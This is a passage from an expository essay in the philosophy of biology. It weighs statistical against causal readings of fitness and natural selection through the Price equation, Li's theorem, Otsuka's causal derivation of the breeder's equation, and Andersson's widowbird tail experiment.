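Pence and Grant Ramsey tried in 2013 to rescue the propensity interpretation with a single formula. Their definition takes one organism and considers all the lines of descent it might found. Each possible line ω has a probability Pr(ω) and a size φ(ω, *t*) at a future time *t*. The fitness of the organism is then

*F* = exp( lim (1/*t*) ∫ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω, *t*) dω ), as *t* increases without limit

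To calculate *F*, we average the logarithms of the possible line sizes, weighted by their probabilities, and divide by the time elapsed. We then find the value this rate approaches in the long run and convert it from a logarithm into a growth factor. In the table, the A founder's line has size 2 to the power *t*, so *F* is 2. The B founder's line has size 2 to the power *t*/2 in even years, so *F* is about 1.41. The formula accounts for the advantage of early breeding, which the count of lifetime offspring does not. It also accounts for variation in offspring number and the risk that a line will die out, without a separate correction for each.

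The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a promising candidate, but lists several conditions, including that crowding limits growth and that population numbers do not fluctuate chaotically. Lines that double forever violate the crowding condition, so the calculation above only illustrates how the formula treats timing. Crowding also seems to limit the formula's uses. If a line never dies out and never exceeds some maximum size, the logarithm of its size stays within bounds while *t* keeps growing, so *F* is exactly 1 however well the line does against its rivals. A population geneticist would need a different measure to predict how much A will increase in the next generation.

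Pence and Ramsey define the fitness of an organism, whereas the equations use the fitness of a trait. They have argued elsewhere that the two are connected, since biologists sometimes estimate trait fitness by studying individual organisms. Statisticalists accept that such studies are useful but deny that anyone can define trait fitness by what the studies measure.

### Trait fitness as a primitive

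One of Walsh and colleagues' four commitments is that trait fitness is primitive, meaning that population-genetic models use it without defining it in terms of anything else. They contrast trait fitness with gas pressure, which physicists can define by the forces that individual molecules exert.

They begin with the ways growth rates differ from average abilities. One, which they take from Sober, is that a type's growth rate can depend on the size of the whole population, including organisms without the trait, while the average ability of the organisms with the trait does not. They then admit that this is not enough, because population size, age structure and migration all depend on individual organisms, and trait fitness might therefore still be a complicated function of what individuals are like.

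Walsh and colleagues also offer an argument based on sampling. A model represents only some of the many causes that affect a population, and assigns probabilities to a range of possible changes. They therefore treat the actual population as a sample from an indefinitely large collection of possible populations that fit the same model. Just as ten tosses of a fair coin and ten tosses of a biased one may each produce five heads, they argue, two populations could have identical arrangements of causes at the individual level and still differ in trait fitness.

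The coin analogy does not quite support this conclusion. A fair coin and a biased one can produce matching runs of tosses, but the coins themselves differ, perhaps because one is heavier on one side. The tosses correspond to realised fitness, and the make-up of the coin corresponds to the abilities of organisms in their surroundings. The analogy therefore shows that actual births and deaths don't determine trait fitness, which a defender of propensities already believes, but not that two populations could match in every ability and circumstance and still differ in trait fitness.

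A statisticalist can answer that no model represents "every ability and circumstance". Someone has to choose which conditions to include and which to average over, and the growth rates depend on that choice. This is a better argument, but its conclusion is that trait fitness depends on the model, which is different from being undefinable. Nothing so far rules out that, once the choice is made, the organisms' abilities determine the growth rates.

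The definition of trait fitness does little to settle whether variation in it causes evolution. According to Walsh and colleagues, Sober thinks that trait fitness can be defined in terms of vernacular fitness, that vernacular fitness has no explanatory use, and that variation in trait fitness causes evolution. They reject all three claims. A philosopher could agree with them about definition and still agree with Sober about causes, since physicists may leave a term such as mass undefined and still use it to describe causes.

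### Two kinds of selection

If "fitness" is ambiguous, then "natural selection" is too, since philosophers commonly define selection by differences in fitness. Grene called her two kinds of selection "two distinct concepts with a common name". Walsh and colleagues develop the distinction by separating two ways a population can change. Darwinian selection concerns changes in lineage structure, which occur when some organisms leave more descendants than others. Modern Synthesis selection concerns changes in trait distribution, which occur when some types become more common.

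Some family lines can spread while others die out without any change in trait frequencies, and trait frequencies can change without any difference in reproduction. Imagine four asexual organisms, two of type A and two of type B. One A organism leaves four offspring and the other none, and the same is true of the two B organisms. Half of the family lines have ended, but the frequency of A is still 0.50. Conversely, if A organisms mutate into B more often than the reverse, the frequency of A can fall even though every organism leaves the same number of offspring. To predict which lines will spread, a biologist needs to know the organisms' abilities and can ignore their types, whereas predicting trait frequencies requires the growth rates of the types but not the identities of their members.

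Fermín Fulda pointed Walsh and colleagues to passages in which other philosophers recognise the same division of labour. Samir Okasha writes that population-genetic models leave out the causes of fitness differences by design. Sober wrote that, as far as the equations are concerned, the values of fitness "may just as well have dropped out of the sky". The remark belongs to his distinction between source laws and consequence laws, so for him, omitting the sources of fitness from the equations didn't imply that fitness has no effects.

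The division concedes a good deal to causalists. Walsh and colleagues accept that Darwinian selection is causal, that vernacular fitness is a causal propensity of organisms, and that a model assigning the wrong vernacular fitnesses is mistaken. A statisticalist who accepts the 2017 statement should not object to the claim that natural selection gave wolves long legs, if it means that long-legged wolves caught more prey and left more cubs. In 2002, Matthen and Ariew saw no reason to separate vernacular from predictive fitness, but in 2017 they and Walsh rely on that separation to specify what they deny.

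Philosophers such as Rosenberg and Bouchard, who locate the causes in what organisms can do, get most of what they wanted, but those who think selection acts at the population level do not, because the causes that Walsh and colleagues accept all involve individual organisms. Some reject the conventional distinction between predictive and causal fitness. *What is Evolutionary Fitness For?* (2015), the abstract of a talk, calls it "somewhere between misleading and false", partly because attempts to repair the causal notion lead to a property that behaves unexpectedly. Pence and Ramsey's formula may be an example, since it turns an ability of one organism into the growth rate of a line over an unlimited future.

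The examples that separate the two kinds of selection are also unlike the cases that interested Darwin. When long legs help wolves catch prey and cubs inherit them, the same births and deaths change the lineage structure and make long legs more common. Walsh and colleagues allow that Darwinian selection may be realised as Modern Synthesis selection, but they insist that the processes differ. A causalist can reply that there is one process in such a population, which a naturalist describes through the abilities of wolves and a geneticist through the growth rates of types. Having two descriptions of a process does not make either description non-causal. Whether the geneticist's description leaves out the causes depends on what her equations assume.

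## The equations of selection as mathematics and as causal laws

Whether the equations of population genetics describe causes depends partly on the assumptions needed to derive them. Two equations that statisticalists cite, the Price equation and Li's theorem, follow from a few lines of algebra, with no assumptions about why organisms live or die. Statisticalists infer that selection, as geneticists represent it, is a mathematical relationship. Causalists reply that mathematics can describe causes too, and that the equations biologists use for prediction don't follow from algebra alone.

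### The Price equation and Li's theorem

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation for the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next. The simplest version assumes perfect inheritance, meaning that every offspring has exactly its parent's trait value.

Suppose that each parent has a trait value *z* and leaves *w* offspring. The number of offspring is then the number of parents multiplied by the mean of *w*. Each parent contributes *w* copies of its trait value, so the offspring's trait values add up to the number of parents multiplied by the mean of *w* × *z*. Dividing this total by the number of offspring gives the offspring's average trait value, and subtracting the parents' average gives the change:

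change in mean *z* = mean(*w* × *z*) / mean(*w*) − mean(*z*)

Over a common denominator, this becomes

change in mean *z* = (mean(*w* × *z*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*z*)) / mean(*w*)

Statisticians call the expression above the line the covariance of *w* and *z*. It is positive if organisms with high trait values tend to leave more offspring than the others, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The Price equation for perfect inheritance is therefore

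change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*)

Four organisms are enough to check it.

| Organism | Trait value *z* | Offspring *w* | *w* × *z* | *w* × *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5.5 |

The covariance is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, and dividing it by the mean of *w*, which is 2, gives a rise of 0.5 in the average value. Counting the offspring gives the same answer. Two of the eight have the value 1 and six have the value 3, so their average is 20/8, or 2.5, compared with 2 among the parents.

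The rule for trait frequencies is a special case. If every A organism scores 1 and every B organism scores 0, the average score is the frequency of A. In the population with 50 of each type, the covariance is 0.5 × 2.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and dividing by the mean of 2 gives the same rise of 0.05 as before.

The trait can be anything measurable, including the number of offspring itself. Suppose that offspring inherit their parent's growth rate, so that an organism with four offspring has grandchildren by fours as well. Putting *w* in place of *z* gives the covariance of *w* with itself, which is its variance, a measure of how widely the values differ. The result is Li's theorem, named after the geneticist C. C. Li:

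change in mean *w* = Var(*w*) / mean(*w*)

In the table, the variance is 5.5 − 2 × 2 = 1.5, so the mean growth rate should rise by 0.75, from 2 to 2.75. Counting directly gives the same result, since the eight offspring leave 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 young, 22 in all, and 22/8 is 2.75. A variance can't be negative, so the mean growth rate never falls as long as offspring inherit growth rates exactly and nothing else alters them. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection also relates an increase in fitness to variation in the population.

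### The argument from mathematical truth

In a passage that Otsuka quotes, Matthen and Ariew call Li's theorem "a general truth about growth regardless of how it is caused". The calculation is the same whether the fourth organism left four offspring because it found more food or because a predator happened to eat its neighbours' young. Matthen and Ariew infer that someone who explains an evolutionary change by applying the theorem has not cited its causes. In 2009 they further argued that it is "simply a mathematical truth" that fitter types are more likely to increase when heritable differences lead to different rates of reproduction.

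Walsh and colleagues call the models substrate neutral because they apply to investments as well as organisms, and they also mention business practices, legal systems and technological change. If an investor puts 100 pounds into each of two funds, one growing by 10% a year and the other by 2%, her money grows by a factor of 1.06 in the first year. The variance of the two growth factors is 0.0016, and dividing it by 1.06 gives 0.0015, so Li's theorem implies a factor of 1.0615 in the second year. Her money does grow by that factor, from 212 to 225.04 pounds. The factor rises because the faster fund holds a larger share of the money in the second year. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the Price equation to languages, and Frank and Bruggeman (2020), in *The Fundamental Equations of Change in Statistical Ensembles and Biological Populations*, show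 that it is equivalent to a general equation that unifies results from thermodynamics, statistics and information theory.

A model that fits both wolves and investment funds has no terms for teeth or dividends, but it may still describe causes. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit, and in both cases it relates causes to their effects. However, the spring equation would be false if springs pulled back less the further they were stretched, whereas the Price equation would hold however organisms behaved. The statisticalist argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that the equations of selection are mathematical truths, and substrate neutrality is more a consequence of that claim than a separate reason.

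### What an interpretation adds

Roberta Millstein, Robert Skipper and Michael Dietrich objected in 2009 that an equation has no causal content, or lack of it, until somebody interprets it. Their example is the formula

(*p* + *q*)² = *p*² + 2*pq* + *q*² = 1

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the formula *p*² + 2*pq* + *q*² gives the Hardy–Weinberg proportions 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 for the offspring of a randomly mating population. It also gives the areas of the pieces of a unit square whose sides are each divided into lengths of 0.6 and 0.4. The algebra alone doesn't show whether it is about mating or about squares. Millstein, Skipper and Dietrich argue that this depends on how people use the formula, and that Fisher and Sewall Wright used binomial formulas of this kind to represent a class of causal processes.

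Selection can be a cause even if geneticists represent it with a theorem. When a shopkeeper takes 30 eggs from a box of 100, the subtraction 100 − 30 = 70 is true a priori, but removing the eggs still causes the box to have fewer in it.

Otsuka thinks the reply is incomplete because, even if there are distinct causal processes in nature, the causalist still has to show that they produce the quantities in the equations. Most causalists attribute drift to births and deaths that have nothing to do with the organisms' traits. Otsuka cites Matthen, who asks why drift appears only in finite populations when such births and deaths happen in infinite ones too. Saying that "drift" refers to a process does not explain this. The reply also doesn't address statisticalists who already grant that births and deaths have causes.

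Alexander Rosenberg and Frédéric Bouchard tried to supply the missing connection in 2005 by arguing that Li's theorem and Fisher's fundamental theorem both follow from their principle of natural selection, applied to competing populations. It is hard to see how equations between quantities follow from a principle that only ranks populations.

### Describing a change and predicting it

Otsuka accepts that the Price equation and Li's theorem are mathematical truths, but he denies that evolutionary theory rests on them, because nobody can predict anything with them. Calculating the covariance in the table requires knowing that the four organisms left 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring. By that time the next generation exists, and with perfect inheritance its average trait value follows from the same counts, so the equation adds no information about it. A predictive equation would use only information about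 the present population.

Otsuka says that biologists seldom if ever use the Price equation in empirical studies of adaptive evolution. He cites only one application, in which Michael Morrissey and colleagues used it in 2012 to check earlier predictions retrospectively.

A statisticalist might answer that trait fitness is an expected growth rate, so a geneticist can make a forecast by putting expected numbers into the equation. But the algebra gives no reason to expect the A and B organisms to keep averaging 2.2 and 1.8 offspring. The forecast therefore requires a further assumption about the world, though this doesn't show that the assumption must be causal.

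The Price equation can also be useful without predicting change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that it is useful mainly because it provides a general theory of selection, and only secondarily, if at all, for prediction. For example, Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton applied it to altruism, behaviour that helps others at a cost to oneself, by splitting the covariance into a part between groups and a part within groups. Groups with many altruists tend to grow faster, but altruists lose ground within each group, so altruism spreads only if the first part outweighs the second. This helps us think about how altruism could evolve, though it doesn't predict what will happen in a particular population.

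### A causal graph for the breeder's equation

Animal breeders and evolutionary biologists do make forecasts, often with the breeder's equation:

change in mean *Z* = *S* × *h*²

Here *Z* is the trait. The selection differential, *S*, is the trait's average when each parent is counted once per offspring, minus its average in the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from genes that parents pass on. Suppose a population of lizards has skin averaging 2 millimetres thick, and the average becomes 2.2 when each lizard is counted once per offspring. If half of the variation is heritable, the next generation's average should be 2.1 millimetres.

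In *Causal Foundations of Evolutionary Genetics*, Otsuka derives standard equations of this kind from causal models. He uses causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed to connect causes with probabilities. An arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second, and an equation for each variable specifies how strongly. In his simplest model, a parent's alleles affect its trait, the trait affects how many offspring it has, and the offspring inherit the alleles, which affect their trait.

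```
alleles X1 … Xn  ──►  trait Z  ──►  number of offspring W
       │                 ▲                    ▲
       │                 U                    V
       ▼
alleles X1′ … Xn′ ──►  offspring's trait Z′  ◄──  U′
```

*U* stands for the environment's effects on the parent's trait, *V* for everything besides the trait that affects its number of offspring, and *U*′ for the environment's effects on the offspring's trait. The model assumes that these three are independent of one another and of the alleles, that all the effects are linear, and that reproduction is asexual and without mutation. If *G* is the combined effect of the alleles on the trait, the equations are

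*Z* = *G* + *U*

*W* = *β* × *Z* + *V*

*Z*′ = *G* + *U*′

The coefficient *β* is the effect of the trait on reproduction. If *β* is 0.5, raising a lizard's *Z* by one unit would give it half an extra offspring on average. The offspring's equation contains the same *G* as the parent's because parent and offspring have the same alleles.

The derivation starts by averaging over the offspring. A parent with *W* offspring counts *W* times, so the offspring's mean is the mean of *W* × *Z*′ divided by the mean of *W*. If the environment is the same on average in both generations, the mean of *Z*′ over all the parents is equal to the mean of *Z*. The steps that gave the Price equation then give

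change in mean *Z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*′) / mean(*W*)

The next step is to put the model's equations into the covariance. Since *V* and *U*′ are independent of everything else in it, they drop out, leaving *β* × Cov(*Z*, *G*). And since *Z* is *G* plus the independent term *U*, the covariance of *Z* and *G* is simply the variance of *G*. Therefore

change in mean *Z* = *β* × Var(*G*) / mean(*W*)

This is the breeder's equation in other symbols. The selection differential *S* is Cov(*W*, *Z*) / mean(*W*), which equals *β* × Var(*Z*) / mean(*W*) in this model. The heritability *h*² is Var(*G*) / Var(*Z*), so the product of the two is *β* × Var(*G*) / mean(*W*). If *β* is 0.5, *G* and *U* each have a variance of 1, and parents average two offspring, then *S* and *h*² are both 0.5 and the trait's mean rises by 0.25.

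Everything on the right-hand side is a feature of the present population and its surroundings, although a biologist may have to estimate *β* from an earlier generation. The model also predicts what would happen if conditions changed. In Otsuka's example, thick skin helps lizards to regulate their temperature. If the climate warms, thick skin becomes less useful, *β* changes, and the trait evolves in a different direction or at a different speed. If someone removes a fixed number of young from every parent regardless of skin, *β* stays the same but the mean of *W* falls, so the skin evolves faster. For the four organisms in the table, removing one offspring from each leaves 0, 0, 1 and 3. All four survivors have the trait value 3, so the average trait value rises by 1 instead of 0.5.

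As Otsuka concedes, however, this derivation shows only that causal assumptions are sufficient, and a purely statistical derivation is available. Suppose that offspring resemble their parents according to the rule

*Z*′ = *a* + *b* × *Z* + *r*

where *a* and *b* are constants and *r* is whatever the rule fails to capture. If the mean of *Z*′ over all the parents equals the mean of *Z*, and if *r* is uncorrelated with the number of offspring, then Cov(*W*, *Z*′) is *b* × Cov(*W*, *Z*), and the change in the mean is *b* × *S*. This is the breeder's equation with *b* as the heritability, and no step refers to a cause.

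The breeder's equation does not follow from algebra alone, but it can be derived without mentioning causes. The causal graph adds a reason to expect *r* to be uncorrelated with reproduction. Without some view of how lizards get their skins and their offspring, a biologist could check this condition in past generations and hope that it continues to hold. The condition would fail if rich feeding grounds gave some lizards both thicker skin and more young. The statistical derivation is valid, but a biologist who wants to rely on it in new conditions will need to know about causes.

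### Kangaroos, goldfish and people called T

Otsuka illustrates the difference with a population consisting of all Americans whose first names begin with T, all kangaroos living in Queensland, and his own three goldfish. If someone records every member's height or length and later counts and measures the descendants, the full version of the Price equation gives the exact change in average height. This would be pointless, but the equation holds for any collection of things with descendants and measurable features.

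The breeder's equation fails for such a group. Goldfish have small offspring and people have large ones, so offspring across the group resemble their parents very closely in size, and a geneticist would estimate heritability at close to 1. Suppose that the taller people among the T's have more children. A heritability near 1 implies that these children will inherit almost all of their parents' extra height, but tall people's children are in fact closer to the average than their parents are. The forecast is wrong because no single set of causes links size, number of offspring and inheritance in people, kangaroos and fish. Otsuka holds that a shared causal structure makes a collection of organisms suitable for a predictive model.

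A statisticalist could welcome this example. Walsh and colleagues distinguish biological populations, in which organisms are born, reproduce and die, from theoretical populations, which need only meet the conditions for applying a model, and they hold that many theoretical populations are not biological. But they also claim that these models explain change, and an equation that fits the kangaroos and the T's as exactly as it fits a herd of deer can hardly explain the deer's evolution. The explanation must come from the numbers that a biologist puts into the equation, such as growth rates, and from whatever justifies her in expecting them to continue.

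### Dividing a change between selection and inheritance

Offspring are seldom exact copies, and the full Price equation has a second term for imperfect inheritance. Let *d* be the difference between the average trait value of a parent's offspring and the parent's own value. Then

change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*) + mean(*w* × *d*) / mean(*w*)

Biologists often read the covariance in the Price equation as the effect of selection and the other term as the effect of transmission bias, meaning mutation and other departures from perfect copying. Okasha and Otsuka (2020) argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that this reading requires assumptions about causes.

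One obstacle is that fitness appears in both terms. Some biologists therefore prefer another form, in which the covariance is between *w* and the offspring's trait value *z* + *d*, and the second term is the unweighted mean of *d*. Both forms are correct, but they divide the change differently. Suppose that the fourth organism's offspring all have the value 2 instead of 3, while the others still breed true. The eight offspring now average 16/8, or 2, so the trait's mean doesn't change. In the usual form, selection contributes 0.5 and transmission −0.5, whereas in the other form they contribute 0.25 and −0.25.

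To choose between them, Okasha and Otsuka ask what would have happened without each factor. Without transmission bias, the fourth organism's young would have had the value 3 and the mean would have risen by 0.5. The mean actually stayed the same, so transmission bias made a difference of −0.5. To remove selection, they give every organism the average number of offspring, which is two here, and change nothing else. The offspring would then have averaged 1.75, a fall of 0.25, so selection made a difference of 0.25. The two differences add up to −0.25 rather than the actual change of zero because the two factors interacted. The most fertile organism was also the one whose offspring differed from it in value.

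The calculation also assumes that changing the number of an organism's offspring wouldn't change their trait values. If the fourth organism's young had the value 2 because four was too many to feed properly, giving it only two would have changed their value too. This assumption is causal, and without it or some other causal assumption there is no definite answer to how much difference selection made. Okasha and Otsuka stress that this is so even if one defines selection as a mere association between trait and fitness. Childless organisms raise a similar difficulty. Price stipulated that *d* is zero for them, which has no effect on his equation, but in the imagined world without selection they do have offspring, so the calculation needs an assumption about what those offspring would have been like.

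Causalists therefore can't simply point to the covariance term as selection's causal contribution, and statisticalists can't treat "the change due to selection" as a figure that comes from counting alone, unless by that phrase they mean only the value of a term.

In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) argues that Okasha and Otsuka motivate applying the equation to cases where hidden common causes prevent anyone from estimating the effects, and then set that difficulty aside for simplicity. He also thinks that they introduce a poorly justified account of counterfactuals, and that partial derivatives of the right-hand side of the equation give a better causal account. A partial derivative is the rate at which a result responds to a small change in one quantity while the others stay fixed. In the original table, for instance, the offspring's average rises at a rate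 of about 0.06 for each additional offspring of the fourth organism. This approach avoids imagining a world without selection, but it still requires deciding what stays fixed. Keeping the trait values fixed as the number of offspring changes is much the same assumption that Okasha and Otsuka identified.

Others use the Price equation as an identity that helps to organise causal information from elsewhere. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* starts from causal models and uses the equation to work out whether and how each causal path changes a trait's average. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* treats the equation as a version of the product rule of calculus, and argues that Fisher's related partition can show what would have happened if a cause had been different.

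### Explaining with statistics alone

Most of these replies concern prediction and the division of change. Statisticalists can accept them and still claim that when a geneticist explains a change in trait frequencies, the explanation contains only statistics. André Ariew, Collin Rice and Yasha Rohwer argued in 2015 that explanations in population genetics are statistically autonomous, meaning that once geneticists have made the assumptions that justify using a statistical model, they deduce the result without further appeal to causes. Ariew, Rice and Rohwer compare this with the kinetic theory of gases, in which physicists explain changes in pressure and temperature through the molecules' average energy without following individual molecules.

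*Natural Selection and the Nature of Statistical Explanations* (Deulofeu Batllori 2023) defends the same view, drawing on the coin-tossing comparison in *The Trials of Life*. Someone who traced the forces on every coin could explain why each one landed as it did, but not why eight heads in ten tosses are so much more likely than eighty in a hundred. The chance of exactly eight in ten is about 4%, and the chance of exactly eighty in a hundred is less than one in a billion. The arithmetic of independent tosses explains this difference, and it applies to dice or births as much as to coins.

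He also argues that explanations in population genetics are structural explanations, a category that the philosopher Philippe Huneman proposed for cases where a system's mathematical structure explains a pattern. Such explanations leave out the causal details and apply more generally than any account of a mechanism could. For example, a structural explanation can show why stones dropped near the top of a hill end up in the valley, whatever path each one takes.

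But this example is doubtful support for statisticalists, because every one of those stones rolls downhill under gravity. An explanation can leave out a stone's path without leaving out the cause of its motion. The gas comparison has a similar weakness, since Walsh and colleagues accept that the pressure of a gas can cause a balloon to burst. An explanation may ignore individual molecules and still cite a cause at a larger scale.

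Marc Lange offers a clearer case of explanation without causes. Students who do worst in one exam tend to do better in the next, even if nobody has taught them anything in between. Suppose that 1,000 equally able students each answer ten questions, with an even chance of getting each one right. Those who score three or less in the first exam will average about five in the second, because their low scores were due to bad luck and there is no reason to expect it to repeat. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean, and it would be a mistake to look for something that caused the improvement.

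Lange calls such explanations "really statistical". He uses them to explain drift, and Deulofeu Batllori draws on Lange's account in defending statistical explanations throughout population genetics. The account is harder to extend to selection, because Lange defines a really statistical explanation as one that depends only on the fact that the process is chancy, not on the particular chances of the various outcomes. An explanation of why A rose from 0.50 to 0.55 does depend on such particulars, since A would have declined if the averages had been 1.8 and 2.2 instead of 2.2 and 1.8.

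Deducing a result may not be enough to explain it. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a geneticist who knows that the frequency of A rose from 0.50 to 0.55 can deduce that A organisms left 1.22 times as many young as B organisms, but the rise doesn't explain the difference in reproduction. Ariew, Rice and Rohwer reply that a statistical explanation not only allows a deduction but also shows how the result would have differed if the population's statistical properties had been different.

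This answer creates a problem for them, because on the interventionist account, an explanation is causal if it shows how a result would change under manipulation. The statisticalist needs to add that the dependence here is mathematical, as with the bachelor and his wedding. Lange similarly argues that small populations stray further from expected frequencies because of the laws of probability, not any law of nature, so he denies that population size is a cause of drift.

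Otsuka has a different complaint about autonomy. To apply a model, biologists have to choose one that suits the population, check that its causal assumptions hold, and then estimate the numbers. He thinks explanations look purely statistical only to someone who considers the last step alone. Lange can respond that an explanation does not have to explain its own premises, a view Deulofeu Batllori adopts. For example, the constant chance that a radioactive atom will decay may have a physical cause, but the explanation of why counts of decays fluctuate more over short periods starts from that constant chance and need not mention the cause.

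The two sides seem to be addressing different questions. Otsuka shows that a biologist needs causal knowledge to be justified in using a model, while the statisticalist claims that this knowledge isn't part of the explanation once the model is in use. Both could be right about a geneticist who explains a change by citing *S* and *h*², which a census can supply. But if she cites *β* and means by it the effect that thicker skin would have on a lizard's number of young, her explanation includes a cause. Even Deulofeu Batllori accepts that autonomous statistical explanations, if they exist, would not prove that selection isn't a population-level cause, though he thinks they would support that conclusion.

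### Causal claims that need no evidence

Statisticalists argue that the equations of selection aren't about causes because they are mathematical truths. Sober challenged this inference in a 2011 paper on a priori causal models of natural selection. An a priori truth is one we can know without observation or experiment. David Hume held that we can discover causes only through experience. Sober agreed with him about claims that one event caused or promoted another. But he thought that models of selection contain claims about what *would* promote what, and that these can be both causal and a priori.

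Fisher's argument about the sexes illustrates what he meant. Suppose that a generation of 20 males and 80 females produces 200 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average 10 offspring and the females 2.5. A parent that has a son instead of a daughter can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren through that child. We can work out without observing any animals that a shortage of males would promote having sons under these conditions, but biologists must observe a population to find out whether it is short of males and whether the shortage led to more sons.

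Lange and Rosenberg replied in the same year that not every claim about what would promote what is a causal claim, and that Sober had not shown that his examples could be a priori while remaining causal. The sex ratio example shows why one might agree. It assumes that males and females mate at random, that sons and daughters cost the same to raise, and that a son will do as well as the average male. A critic can say that the causes are all in these assumptions about what animals do, and that the a priori part is just arithmetic. Sober's defender can answer that the conclusion, that a shortage of males would favour parents who have sons, is still about what would make a difference to what. Whether that is enough to make it causal depends on one's theory of causation, and biological evidence can't settle it.

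The breeder's equation has the same structure. Otsuka describes it as a theorem of causal graph theory, so anyone can prove without observing any lizards that *if* the graph describes a population, the mean of the trait will change by *β* × Var(*G*) / mean(*W*). He calls the equation empirical because a real population may not fit the graph. By that standard, the claim that a particular population obeys Li's theorem is empirical too, since its members may not inherit their growth rates. Li's theorem requires only that offspring grow at their parents' rates, whereas Otsuka's version of the breeder's equation requires, among other things, that the trait affect how many offspring an organism leaves. A biologist cannot establish this from the covariance between skin thickness and number of offspring in a census alone.

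## Causing reproductive success and merely accompanying it

A trait can be common among successful organisms without contributing to their success. Sober distinguished "selection for" traits that cause success from "selection of" whatever accompanies them, and explained the difference with his young son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sends the smallest to the bottom. Balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black in the passage by Sober quoted on the blog Hodges' Model (2017). Shaking therefore produces selection of black balls as well as of small ones. But there is selection only for smallness, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through the holes.

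One can check this by intervening. A small green ball painted pink still falls to the bottom, but one wrapped in tape until it is too wide for the holes stays higher up. Counting the balls would not show whether size or color is responsible, since the number of green balls at the bottom always equals the number of small ones. Biologists face the same difficulty when one gene affects several traits. *The Nature of Selection* and *From Toys to Games* both discuss cases in which one trait improves an organism's chances and another spreads only because it is linked to the first.

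As long as colour and size go together, either one predicts which balls will reach the bottom. A statisticalist could therefore say that selection for a trait is causal, but that a model of changing frequencies can ignore it. Otsuka argues that ignoring it can make the model's predictions wrong.

### When food affects both antlers and offspring

Walsh, Lewens and Ariew held in 2002 that adaptive evolution requires only that types differ in their expected number of offspring. Otsuka replies that a trait evolves in response to selection only if it affects the number of offspring, and that a correlation between the two isn't enough. One condition can be met without the other when there is a confounder, a common cause of the trait and of reproductive success, such as good feeding grounds.

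Suppose a population of stags is divided into four equal groups, with genes for small or large antlers and with or without good pasture. Genes for small antlers contribute 200 grams of antler, genes for large antlers contribute 400, and good pasture adds another 200. For simplicity, the example ignores the mothers and assumes that each calf inherits its father's genes but has an even chance of growing up on good pasture. In one version, only food affects how many offspring a stag has, and in the other, only antlers do.

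| Genes | Pasture | Antlers | Offspring if only food matters | Offspring if only antlers matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small antlers | Poor | 200 g | 1 | 1 |
| Small antlers | Good | 400 g | 3 | 2 |
| Large antlers | Poor | 400 g | 1 | 2 |
| Large antlers | Good | 600 g | 3 | 3 |

In both versions, stags with 200-gram antlers average one offspring, those with 400-gram antlers average two, and those with 600-gram antlers average three. The antlers average 400 grams, or 450 if we count each stag once per offspring, so the selection differential is 50 grams. Half of the variation in antler weight comes from genes, so the breeder's equation predicts that the average will rise by 25 grams.

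If antler size affects how many calves a stag leaves, the forecast is right. Five of every eight calves have the genes for large antlers, and the next generation's antlers average 425 grams. If only food matters, the forecast is wrong, because stags with those genes are no more likely to live on good pasture and so leave no more calves than the others. The next generation's antlers still average 400 grams.

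Otsuka's condition needs a qualification. Green balls reach the bottom although their colour has no effect, and a useless trait can spread if the genes behind it also do something useful. Otsuka allows for this when he mentions that selection can act on skin thickness indirectly if thickness is connected with another trait, such as speed. The forecast depends on whether the genes behind the trait end up in more than their share of the offspring. This can happen because the trait affects reproduction, but not if the trait and reproduction are associated entirely because of food.

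### Changing the length of a widowbird's tail

Biologists can rule out confounders by altering the trait themselves. Otsuka cites a classic example, the long-tailed widowbird. Males have bodies about 15 centimetres long and tails about 40 centimetres long, while females have short tails. Darwin had suggested that such ornaments evolve because females prefer males that have them. *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (Andersson 1982) tested this in the field in Kenya.

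According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, the experiment used nine matched groups of four territorial males, with treatments assigned at random within each group. Andersson cut one male's tail to about 15 centimetres and glued the removed feathers onto another male, making his tail about 25 centimetres longer. A third male had his tail cut and glued back at its original length, and a fourth received only a leg ring. Andersson told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he had first planned to use only ringed birds for comparison, but added the third treatment because he worried that cutting and gluing might have an effect of its own.

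He measured mating success by searching each territory every week for nests with eggs or young. Before the experiment the groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails had the most new nests in their territories, the males with shortened tails had the fewest, and the two groups with tails of normal length were in between.

Food cannot easily explain this result, because a well-fed male was as likely to have his tail shortened as lengthened. Andersson also found that males with shortened tails kept their territories for as long as the others did, which counts against the idea that long tails help males compete with one another. A census showing that long-tailed males had more nests would not have ruled out either food or competition.

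Andersson told Sridhar that he could not test which male had fathered the young in each nest, because DNA methods were not yet available. By 2016, nobody had done another study of mate choice in this species, though researchers had found similar preferences in other birds. The experiment also doesn't show that widowbirds' tails were getting longer, since a long tail may harm males in ways that a count of nests would miss. The experiment is strong evidence that tail length affects mating success, but forecasting evolution requires more than that.

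### The red deer of Rum

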